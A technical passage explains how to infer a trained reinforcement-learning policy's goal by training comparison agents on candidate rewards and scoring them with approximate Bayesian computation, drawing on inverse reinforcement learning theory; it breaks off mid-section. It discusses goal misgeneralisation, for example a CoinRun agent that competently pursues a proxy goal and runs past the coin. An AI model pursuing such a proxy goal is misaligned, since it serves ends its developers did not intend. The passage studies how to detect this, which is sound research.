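# Inferring a policy's goal by training reinforcement-learning agents on candidate rewards

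## How the method works

Training agents on candidate rewards helps an investigator infer what goal a trained reinforcement-learning system pursues. The investigator can observe the system's behaviour but cannot read its goal off its weights. They therefore write down several reward functions that could explain the behaviour, train new agents on each, and compare those agents with the system. They then raise the probability of rewards whose agents behave like the system and lower the probability of the rest. The technique combines earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward from behaviour, and approximate Bayesian computation, a family of statistical methods for models that can be simulated but whose likelihood cannot be calculated.

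### Environments, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment. The usual mathematical model of an environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each action $a$ in each state $s$. In a neural-network agent, the policy is the network with its weights.

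A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every step the agent takes. The return is the sum of those numbers over time, with later ones counting for less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use "reward function" and "goal" as synonyms, and define the expected return of a policy in a level $\ell$ (one particular layout of the environment) as

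$$V^R(\pi;\ell) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that $R$ assigns to step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal for $R$ if no other policy has a higher expected return. Training algorithms push a policy towards higher return and usually stop somewhere short of the optimum. Where they stop depends partly on luck: the seed, a number that fixes the initial weights and the random draws during training, can change the policy that comes out. The target policy is the trained policy whose goal the investigator wants to know.

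Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This problem has no unique solution, because many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore computed a probability distribution over rewards instead of picking one. Computing this distribution requires an observation model, which is a rule for how likely each behaviour is under a given reward. A popular rule, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) mention in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, makes the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ (a sequence of states and actions) proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$,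 so mistakes that lose more reward are less likely. Trained networks do not necessarily follow this pattern. A network may ignore an object that never mattered in training, however much reward it loses by doing so. Candidate-reward training replaces IRL's formula with an actual training run, using approximate Bayesian computation as the statistical method.

### Approximate Bayesian computation

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability of each parameter value before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under that value. The product, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior. For many scientific models, there is no way to compute the likelihood. *Fundamentals and Recent Developments in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Lintusaari, Gutmann and colleagues, 2016) describes such a model as a function $M(\theta, V)$ that turns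 parameters $\theta$ and random numbers $V$ into data. Its running example is a simulated tuberculosis outbreak. Running the simulation once is easy, but to compute the likelihood of an observed pattern of infections, one would have to add up the probabilities of every chain of transmission that could have led to it, and the number of chains is astronomical.

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) therefore relies on simulation alone. Its simplest form, rejection ABC, goes like this:

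1. Draw a parameter value $\theta$ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at $\theta$ to get simulated data $y$.
3. Measure the discrepancy $d(y, y_0)$ between the simulated data and the observed data $y_0$.
4. Keep $\theta$ if the discrepancy is no larger than a tolerance $\epsilon$, discard it otherwise, and start again.

The values that survive are a sample from an approximate posterior,

$$p_\epsilon(\theta \mid y_0) \propto p(\theta)\,\Pr\big(d(Y_\theta, y_0) \le \epsilon\big),$$

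in which $Y_\theta$ stands for the simulator's random output at $\theta$. The survival rate does the work of the likelihood: a value that lands near the observed data in 30 per cent of runs survives three times as often as a value that does so in 10 per cent.

A tolerance of zero gives the exact posterior if only identical data sets have a discrepancy of zero, but it can reject almost every simulation. In the tuberculosis example, Lintusaari and colleagues left only the transmission rate unknown and required an exact match; 20 million simulated outbreaks gave 40,000 matches, or 0.2 per cent. A looser tolerance keeps more draws but spreads out the posterior. The choice of discrepancy also affects the result. When they compared outbreaks by the number of infection clusters relative to sample size, the posterior looked the same as with the full data. When they used a measure of genetic diversity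 instead, it shifted towards higher transmission rates and grew wider, even at zero tolerance.

Running the simulator once per parameter value gives a crude estimate of the survival rate. A steadier estimate comes from running it $M$ times at the same value and taking the share of runs that fall within the tolerance. Masini, Viscardi and Baccini (2026) describe this version in *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS*, though they use ABC to learn how an environment responds to actions and take the rewards as known. Much current work in the field replaces the accept-or-discard step with a neural network. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, describes generating a large set of simulations, training an inference network on them, and then applying it to the observed data. This approach still requires a simulator, a prior, and enough runs to learn from.

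### From simulator to training run

The method infers a policy's goal by treating a reward function as the parameter and a training run as the simulator. The seed replaces the random numbers $V$, the newly trained agent's behaviour is the simulated data, and the target policy's behaviour is the observed data. The method has five steps.

1. **List the candidate rewards** and give each a prior probability. The candidate set may be a short list ("reach the coin", "reach the right-hand end of the level", "avoid enemies") or a range of parameters, such as the weight on speed against safety.
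2. **Train comparison agents** on each candidate, with several seeds. With only one agent per candidate, an investigator could not tell the effect of the reward from the luck of the seed.
3. **Run the comparison agents and the target policy in probe environments**, where the candidates call for different behaviour. No agent learns anything at this stage; the weights stay frozen.
4. **Measure the discrepancy** between each comparison agent and the target policy, for instance the difference in how often they finish at the right-hand end.
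5. **Form the posterior** from the share of each candidate's agents that fall within the tolerance.

With $K$ seeds per candidate, and $d_{ik}$ for the discrepancy of the agent trained on candidate $R_i$ with seed $k$, the posterior is

$$P(R_i \mid \text{target}) \propto p(R_i)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[d_{ik} \le \epsilon],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. A short list needs no random draws from the prior, since one can train the same number of agents on every candidate and weight the results afterwards.

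In a made-up example, two candidates, "coin" and "right-hand end", start with equal priors and get ten agents each. Eight of the right-hand-end agents and one of the coin agents fall within the tolerance. The posterior for "right-hand end" is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. One more coin agent within the tolerance would have lowered it to 0.80, so ten seeds per candidate give only a coarse estimate. The probabilities are also relative to the list of candidates, since they sum to one whether or not the true goal is on it.

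The formula assumes the target policy is another sample from the training process that produced the comparison agents. If the target had a different network, more training, or a different mix of levels, training it on a given reward would have produced different results from the comparison runs. This difference is the simulator error, and running more seeds will not remove it.

### The reward in training and the goal pursued

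A policy's "goal" can mean the reward its developers trained it on or what it now steers towards, including in places it has never encountered. These can differ, and the method needs a different experiment to infer each.

Langosco and colleagues provide the standard example, a modified version of the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so a policy rewarded for reaching the coin may instead learn to head for the right-hand end. When they moved the coin in tests, the agent generally ran past it.

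Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit, in new environments, of a goal other than the one the training reward was meant to teach. An agent that gets stuck or moves aimlessly in a new level has lost a capability, which is a separate kind of failure. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation formally by comparing two explanations of a policy's behaviour. The first treats the policy as an agent with some reward and averages the probability of its trajectories over a prior on rewards. The second treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule with no aim, and averages over a prior on such rules. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent explanation gives its trajectories the higher average probability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the policy must still be capable of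 the intended task in the new environment. In that paper, a behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well. The policy need not represent the goal internally, and several goals may fit the same behaviour.

If the question is which reward the target was trained on, the comparison agents should repeat its training as closely as possible, with the coin always at the right-hand end. But in those levels, "10 for touching the coin" and "10 for reaching the right-hand end" give reward at the same moments. If episodes also end at the same moments, two runs with the same seed produce agents with identical weights. No probe environment can distinguish these agents, so the ratio of the two candidates' posterior probabilities is the same as the ratio of their priors. The method can still rule out a candidate such as "avoid enemies", which would have given different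 rewards in training.

Comparison agents trained on the coin reward may run past a displaced coin, as the target does, and so match it closely. An investigator would be wrong to conclude from this match that the target wants coins, because the match is only evidence about the target's training reward.

To infer which goal the policy pursues now, the investigator needs comparison agents that actually pursue each candidate goal, so the two rewards must differ while those agents train. The investigator therefore places the coin at random in the training levels. Agents trained on "coin" can then earn their reward reliably only by seeking the coin, while its position doesn't affect the reward of agents trained on "right-hand end". The investigator then tests the target policy and both groups in a probe level where the coin is on a high ledge, away from the direct route. The two groups behave differently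 there, and the investigator can see which one the target resembles. The ledge makes it less likely that a policy that ignores the coin will touch it by accident. This does sometimes happen, and Langosco and colleagues computed a baseline rate for it.

An agent trained to reach the coin may still learn to head for the right-hand end if the coin is rarely out of its usual place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (here, the right-hand end) is also optimal for the true goal (the coin). Training in such a level never penalizes following the proxy. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than a set amount $C$ short of the best return under the true goal. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, the rest are non-distinguishing, and returns are scaled to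 lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can therefore settle on the proxy-following policy. For example, if the coin is displaced in one level out of a hundred and training stops two per cent short of the best return, a "coin" agent could still be heading for the right-hand end. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. The sensible precaution is to check that each comparison agent earns a high return on its own reward in the probe levels before using it as an example of that goal.

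A drawback of scattering the coins is that the comparison agents no longer share the target's training history. After more varied levels, they may jump or dodge differently for reasons unrelated to goals. Measuring discrepancy by where the agent ends up, rather than by every button press, would mostly exclude these differences in style.

### Where the idea comes from

Inverse reinforcement learning methods have long solved a control problem for every reward they consider. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the typical algorithm as two nested loops, an outer one that adjusts the reward and an inner one that solves a full reinforcement-learning problem for it. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022) set out to remove the nesting because of its computational burden. In both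 papers, the inner loop serves only to find the best policy for a reward, so a faster way of finding that policy would do just as well.

Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, ran reinforcement learning inside ABC to fit a model of how people search computer menus. Training an agent for each simulation took several hours, which made rejection ABC too slow, so they used a variant that needs fewer simulations. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, turned the approach into a general algorithm that picks reward parameters, runs reinforcement learning, simulates the resulting policy, and measures the discrepancy from the data. They approximate the likelihood by the probability that the discrepancy stays within a tolerance, and describe the approach as "IRL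 through imitation learning".

Both of these papers still aim for an optimal or nearly optimal policy at each parameter value. Langosco and colleagues suggested something closer to the present method when they defined goal misgeneralisation. Their alternative to the exponential rule was to define the probability of a trajectory under a reward as its probability density when one trains a reinforcement-learning algorithm on that reward and records what the agent does. The observation model then includes the algorithm's typical errors. In a footnote, they dismissed this choice as intractable to compute. ABC avoids part of this problem because it needs only samples from the distribution, not its density, but each sample still requires a training run.

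## Theory: the learning algorithm as the observation model

Langosco and colleagues propose defining the probability of behaviour by training on a reward, which makes the learning algorithm the observation model. Most theory of reward inference deals with simpler models, in which a formula turns each reward into a policy. It covers which rewards an observer can tell apart and how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. Both questions also apply to training runs, but some of the answers change because training on one reward can produce many different policies.

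### Four observation models

IRL research mostly relies on three formulas, which *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) sets out together. The table adds the training-run model beneath them.

| Observation model | Policy under reward $R$ | What else the observer must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | takes only actions with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$ | environment, discount factor |
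| Boltzmann-rational | $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$ | the same, and a temperature parameter $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | maximises $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R_t + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right]$ | the same, and a weight $\alpha$ |
| Training run | whatever the algorithm produces from $R$ and a seed | the whole training pipeline |

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more expected return. It acts at random when $\beta = 0$ and approaches optimal behavior as $\beta$ grows. A maximum-causal-entropy agent receives a bonus for entropy $H$, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over actions. It also receives this bonus in future states, so it may give up some reward to reach a state with many acceptable options.

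Each formula gives exactly one policy per reward, once the optimality model has a rule for breaking ties. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) treats reinforcement-learning agents the same way. It defines a planner as any map from parameters, such as a reward, to behaviour. It also assumes that the planner's optimisation has a single global optimum, which is often untrue of real training runs.

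Jarrett and colleagues also recall a "no free lunch" result, which says that an observer can learn nothing useful about an agent's aims from behaviour alone without assuming something about the planner. For example, an agent that seeks coins incompetently can behave like one that avoids them competently. Observers of people have to guess at the planner, but a trained policy's developers have the training code and can run it again. This is the main theoretical attraction of the training-run model, though outsiders without the code still have to guess.

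### Averaging the likelihood over seeds

Suppose the data $D$ are the actions $a_j$ that the target took in states $s_j$. Under any of the three formulas, the likelihood of $D$ is the product of the probabilities $\pi_R(a_j \mid s_j)$. Under the training-run model, it is the average of that product over seeds,

$$P(D \mid R) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{seed}}\left[\prod_j \pi_{R,\text{seed}}(a_j \mid s_j)\right] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\prod_j \pi_{R,k}(a_j \mid s_j),$$

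where $\pi_{R,k}$ is the comparison agent trained on $R$ with seed $k$. The environment's own randomness is the same under every reward, so it cancels when the investigator compares candidates. The sum on the right is an unbiased estimate of the density that Langosco and colleagues called intractable. It is also a very noisy one, since a product over thousands of actions is minute for all but the closest agent, and a single seed may supply nearly the whole sum. Recording one coarse outcome per level, such as whether the agent took the coin, makes the problem milder.

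An invented example shows why the order of averaging matters. A target policy takes the coin in 4 of 20 probe levels. The investigator trained five comparison agents on "coin" and five on "right-hand end", and measured how often each agent takes the coin. For an agent that takes the coin at rate $p$, the probability of exactly 4 coins in 20 levels is $\binom{20}{4}p^4(1-p)^{16}$.

| Seed | "Coin" agent's rate | Probability of 4 in 20 | "Right-hand end" agent's rate | Probability of 4 in 20 |
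|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.95 | $6 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.20 | 0.218 |
| 3 | 0.85 | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.15 | 0.182 |
| 4 | 0.90 | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.30 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.035 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.0070 | 0.17 | 0.142 |

The average likelihoods are 0.142 and 0.0070, a ratio of about 20 to 1 in favour of "right-hand end". With equal priors, its posterior probability is 0.95.

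The likelihoods must be multiplied across levels within each policy before averaging across policies, because the target came from one training run and the same policy played all 20 levels. The levels are independent only once the policy is fixed. Averaging the rates first, to get 0.80 and 0.17, would treat the target as if it were retrained with a new seed before every level. The probability of 4 coins in 20 would then be about $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ at 0.80 and 0.205 at 0.17, which is about 16 million times as high. Twenty different "coin" agents, one per level, would almost never miss 16 coins between them, but a single agent whose training run went like seed 5 would miss many coins, level after level. The two calculations agree only when there is a single probe level.

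Nearly all the likelihood for "coin" comes from one agent, seed 5. Without it, the correct calculation would give odds of about 3 billion to 1 against "coin". The odds are 20 to 1 if runs like seed 5 happen one time in five, but about 80 to 1 if they happen one time in twenty. Five seeds are too few to distinguish these rates, so the estimate is much less certain than 20 to 1 suggests.

Seed 5 belongs in the calculation if the investigator wants to know which reward the developers used, because training on "coin" sometimes produces such an agent. If the question is instead what the target pursues now, seed 5 is a poor example of pursuing coins, because it takes the coin in only 40 per cent of levels. The check on comparison agents' returns would probably exclude it, and the evidence against "coin" would become overwhelming. The likelihood would then depend heavily on the minimum return the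 investigator set for passing the check.

### Rewards that produce the same policy

Even perfect knowledge of a policy leaves its reward partly undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much under the maximum-causal-entropy model. They take a policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and let $v$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then has $\pi$ as its optimal policy and $v$ as its value function, the expected return from each state with the entropy bonus included:

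$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of each next state. Since $v$ is arbitrary, so is a large part of the reward. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent ones, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves 100 free, one value per state. The policy does not show whether an action is attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

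Cao and colleagues prove that a reward can be determined, up to an added constant, from two policies that are optimal for it under different discount factors or transition probabilities. The two settings must differ enough that a certain set of linear equations has only trivial solutions. The better conditioned those equations are, the more precisely the reward can be recovered from estimated policies.

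A probe environment does not supply this second policy, because the theorem requires an agent that has optimised its behaviour for both settings, and a frozen target carries over what it learned in the first. The target's behaviour in the probe depends on how its network generalises as well as on the reward it received. The result would apply more directly if the developers had trained two policies on the same unknown reward with different discount factors.

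The freedom in $v$ takes the form of reward shaping, a standard way of giving an agent extra guidance during training. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$ for each state and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an endless episode the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and on nothing the agent does. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and $R$ and $R'$ rank all policies identically. (If episodes end, the designer must set $\Phi$ to zero at the end for the cancellation to work.)

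Training can nevertheless go very differently on the two rewards. For example, an agent might be in a corridor of fifty squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching a coin at the far end. Until the agent reaches the coin by chance, every episode has zero reward, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. If $\Phi$ is the fraction of the corridor already covered, the shaped reward gives the agent a little for each step forward, starting in the first episode. After a short training run, the agent trained on the shaped reward may walk straight to the coin while the other still wanders near the start.

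The training-run model can thus separate rewards that the three formulas cannot. This is useful for finding out which reward the developers used. For inferring a goal it is a nuisance, because $R$ and $R'$ express the same preferences, and a candidate could lose merely because the investigator wrote it in a form that trains badly. The remedy is to treat shaped versions as variants of one candidate, divide that candidate's prior among them, and add up their weighted likelihoods:

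$$P(D \mid \text{goal}) = \sum_{R} p(R \mid \text{goal})\, P(D \mid R).$$

### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate consider an observer who believes that behaviour follows a model $f$, a function from rewards to policies, when it actually follows another function $g$. The observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and infers some reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The model is robust to this mistake if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate count two rewards as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, by a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

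Under the weaker standard, an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model still recovers an equivalent reward if the agent gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability. Under the stricter standard, the observer can be wrong only about the temperature in the Boltzmann model, or only about the weight $\alpha$ in the maximum-causal-entropy model. The optimality model is not robust to any error under either standard.

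A misgeneralised policy fails to meet even the generous condition. When Langosco and colleagues' agent ran past a displaced coin, its most probable actions in that level were bad under the coin reward. An observer applying the Boltzmann formula there would probably conclude that the agent had been rewarded for something else. That conclusion may correctly describe what the policy now steers towards, but it is wrong about the training reward.

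All three formulas also fail if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate found the result for discounting surprising, since researchers choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one produced a policy. They expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward, but their paper only distinguished equivalent rewards from non-equivalent ones.

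*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) later replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards. The calculation first removes differences due to shaping or to moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. It then scales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. By this measure, even slight errors in the observer's assumptions can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

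Skalse and Abate prove that a model withstands small changes to the policy if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model meets this condition when all rewards are possible. For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent with a tiny reward for taking coins behaves almost at random, and so does one with a tiny penalty for taking them. Their policies are nearly identical although their preferences are opposite, so a slight error in measuring the policy could reverse the inferred preference.

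Their other main results concern the discount factor and the transition probabilities. If shaping leaves a model's policies unchanged, then using a discount factor of $\gamma_1$ when the agent used $\gamma_2$ can produce a reward at distance 0.5 or more from the true one, even if the two values are arbitrarily close. The reason lies in the shaping term, which one can rewrite as

$$\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\Phi(s').$$

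At discount factor $\gamma_2$, the bracket is harmless shaping, but the last term is a real reward for reaching certain states. If $\Phi$ is large enough, this term outweighs everything else, however small the gap between $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. A similar argument applies to transition probabilities. A wrong temperature is harmless, though, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

These worst-case results show that some reward exists for which the inference fails badly, but not how often such rewards occur. Skalse and Abate suggest a more probabilistic definition of robustness as further work, and point out that restricting the set of possible rewards could remove the bad cases. Their earlier paper describes an example in which each possible reward function gives reward for only a single transition. The discount factor then does not affect which policies are optimal, so assuming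 the wrong one may do no harm.

### Applying the theorems to training runs

The theorems are about functions that give one policy per reward, and training is such a function once the seed is fixed. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) handle a similar difficulty, where agents have several optimal policies to choose from. They assume that each agent has some fixed way of choosing, unknown to the observer, and call a model robust only if it is robust for every possible way of choosing. For seeds this test would be very strict, because one unusual run could make a model fail, however rare such runs are. Averaging the likelihood over seeds instead weights each kind of outcome by how often it occurs.

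The condition that distant rewards produce distant policies applies to any function and any set of rewards, including a short candidate list. With a short list, an investigator can measure how far apart the comparison agents are before looking at the target. In the invented coin example, the two groups are far apart overall, but one "coin" agent has a rate of 0.4 and one "right-hand end" agent has a rate of 0.3. An error of 0.1 in the target's measured rate could make an agent of one kind look like one of the other. New probe levels that widen this gap would help more than extra episodes in the old levels. A wide gap between the comparison agents is reassuring only if the true goal is on the list.

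The results on discount factors and transition probabilities do not apply directly to the training-run model. They assume that shaping, or moving reward between outcomes, leaves the policy unchanged, which is generally not true of a finite training run. Skalse and Abate allow for this exception by excluding models in which behaviour depends on features of the reward that do not affect the ranking of policies, though they expect most natural models not to depend on such features. This exception does not make the training-run model robust, because a wrong discount factor in the comparison runs still adds to the simulator error. If training runs long enough to reach the optimum, shaping no longer affects the policy and the results apply.

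The example of the minuscule reward is easier to apply here. A learning algorithm given almost no reward may barely change the network, so agents trained on a tiny bonus and on a tiny penalty would both stay close to their initial policies. Using candidate rewards of similar, reasonable scale avoids this, as long as the target was not itself trained on a tiny reward.

A preference for simple rewards cannot make up for missing evidence. Such a preference is an inductive bias, a fixed rule for choosing one reward among all those that fit. Skalse and Abate prove that no such rule improves a learner's guarantees if every reward could be the true one. When two candidates produce the same policy, the rule always chooses the same one, so it is wrong whenever the other is true.

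Collecting more data from the target also helps only up to a point. Skalse and Abate's framework mainly covers the case of unlimited data, where the observer knows the policy exactly. Even then, if the target was trained, the observer has only one sample of the many policies that training on its reward might have produced.

### Giles and Chan's learning agents

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) tested a learning algorithm as an observation model. Standard IRL assumes the demonstrator is stationary, meaning its policy does not change. People who are still learning a task violate this assumption, so Giles and Chan asked what an observer gains by modelling the learning. They simulated all the demonstrators, so they knew the true rewards.

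Their observer keeps one simulated learner for each candidate reward. All of them start in the same state as the demonstrator. After each trajectory from the demonstrator, the observer does the following:

1. Calculate how probable the demonstrator's actions were under each simulated learner's current policy, and update the posterior.
2. Fill in the rewards that the demonstrator would have received along that trajectory under each candidate.
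3. Update each simulated learner on the trajectory with those rewards.

The simulated learners have the same experiences as the demonstrator, so the observer does not need to average over seeds. The demonstrators keep a table of estimated action values, starting at zero, and choose actions by the Boltzmann rule. Giles and Chan varied how the table is updated. Some learners use Q-learning, which relies on the current estimate of the next state's value, while others use direct evaluation, which relies on the rewards received through the end of the episode. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 interpolates between the two methods.

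Suppose action A leads to an apple and action B to a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the outcomes are swapped. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the two actions are equivalent, so a stationary agent's choices reveal nothing about which fruit it prefers. A learning agent does not know that the actions are equivalent. If it chooses A, gets an apple and then becomes more likely to choose A, an observer can infer that it likes apples.

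The ambiguous environment, which has four states and three actions, tests the same effect on shaping. Giles and Chan took an arbitrary reward and shaped it in three ways, giving four candidates under which a fully trained agent would have the same Boltzmann policy. In ten experiments of 500 trajectories each, the observer's posterior probability for the true reward stayed at the prior of one in four when the demonstrator was stationary. It converged to 1 when the demonstrator learned by direct evaluation with $\beta = 5$, because shaping changed how the demonstrator learned and the observer could see this.

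The second environment is a five-by-five gridworld with one hole and two rewarding squares. Each rewarding square is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so there are 25 candidate rewards, each with a prior of 4 per cent. The agent sometimes slips sideways. Over 150 experiments, the learning demonstrator could be more informative than the stationary one when actions were noisy ($\beta = 2$), but the stationary demonstrator was more informative at $\beta = 10$. In randomly generated environments with three to six states, a single trajectory from a learner was less informative than one from a stationary agent, but a sequence of 200 could be more informative.

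Giles and Chan then gave the observer the wrong model of the demonstrator. When the observer treated a Q-learning demonstrator as stationary, the posterior probability of the true reward after 181 trajectories was barely above the 4 per cent prior. Treating a stationary demonstrator as a learner was about as bad. The observer did much better when it correctly assumed learning but used the wrong $\lambda$. With a demonstrator at $\lambda = 0.5$, the posterior probability of the true reward was at least 20 per cent for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. Only the most extreme mismatches in $\lambda$ did about as badly as assuming no learning.

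Twenty per cent is five times the prior, but it leaves up to 80 per cent spread over the other 24 rewards. The observer knew the correct $\beta$ throughout, and every environment was small enough for exact calculation. The experiments therefore support modelling an agent as a learner when the observer can watch it learn, even if the model's settings are slightly wrong.

### When only the finished policy is visible

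Giles and Chan's observer replays the learner's sequence of experiences, but an investigator with a finished target policy has usually seen none of that sequence. The investigator must instead average over the sequences that might have occurred, and can do so by training comparison agents with different seeds.

The result from the ambiguous environment does not hold if training has converged. All four shaped rewards then lead to the same Boltzmann policy, so the reward used in training cannot be identified from the finished policy. Giles and Chan expect their learners to reach that policy in simple environments but do not guarantee it, since an agent may explore too little. If training stopped early, the finished policy may keep traces of the shaping, such as good behaviour in one part of the environment and near-random behaviour in another. These traces also depend on the seed and the length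 of training, so the investigator needs an accurate copy of the pipeline to interpret them.

Treating the demonstrator as stationary is also less harmful late in training. In the gridworld, inference from single trajectories was worst at the beginning and improved as the learner approached the policy that the stationary observer expected. The figure of barely 4 per cent includes the early, misleading trajectories. For a finished policy that has nearly converged, an ordinary Boltzmann formula might do almost as well as retraining, with far less computation. Retraining is more likely to be worthwhile when the target policy is far from optimal in the probe environments, such as one that runs past coins.

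The tolerance to a wrong $\lambda$ is harder to carry over to a comparison agent trained from scratch. In the experiments, the demonstrator's real trajectories repeatedly brought the simulated learners back towards its actual experience. A comparison agent collects its own experience, so an early mistake about how the target learns may lead it to visit different states and move further from the target's experience. This does no lasting harm if both agents converge to the same policy. If they do not, the experiments do not show how much tolerance remains.

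A direct test in the same gridworld would take little compute. One could reveal only each demonstrator's final policy, train several new learners on each of the 25 rewards, and average the likelihoods over seeds. Repeating this with shorter and longer training, and with the wrong $\lambda$, would show when retraining beats the Boltzmann formula.

Developers can recover part of the learning process if they save checkpoints, which are copies of a policy made at intervals during training. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, infer a reward from a sequence of such policies by assuming that each update follows the gradient, the direction that raises the agent's return fastest. They extend the method to recorded trajectories. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also uses a learning agent's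 trajectories, and assumes that the agent's learning rate is small and known to the observer. A developer can look up the learning rate in the training configuration, but most outside investigators have to guess it.

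## Measuring how far two policies' behaviour differs

In the invented CoinRun example, the investigator compared agents by how often they took the coin. A different candidate might have been closest to the target if the investigator had compared button presses, routes or episode lengths instead. The result also depends on which states the investigator compares the agents in.

### A gridworld with three agents

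An agent starts in the bottom-left square of a four-by-four grid and moves one square at a time. In the usual layout, a coin lies in the top-right corner. Three agents have learned to get there:

- The **sideways-first coin agent** moves to the coin's column, then up or down to the coin.
- The **upward-first coin agent** moves to the coin's row, then sideways to the coin.
- The **corner agent** heads for the top-right corner wherever the coin is, moving sideways first.

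In a probe environment, the coin lies in the top-left corner instead. An episode ends when the agent reaches its own goal. The table compares the sideways-first coin agent with each of the others.

| Discrepancy | Usual layout: other coin agent | Usual layout: corner agent | Coin moved: other coin agent | Coin moved: corner agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states with different actions | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
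| Distance between distributions of squares visited | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Difference in path length | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 steps |
| Difference in share of episodes with the coin taken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best possible accuracy of a classifier | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The two coin agents have the same goal but take different routes in the usual layout, and three of the five measures place them far apart. The corner agent has a different goal, but in that layout it makes the same moves as the sideways-first coin agent, so no measure can separate them. Moving the coin reverses both results.

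### Actions in the same states

The most direct comparison puts two policies in the same states and measures how far their action probabilities diverge. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, average this divergence over a reference distribution of states $\mu$:

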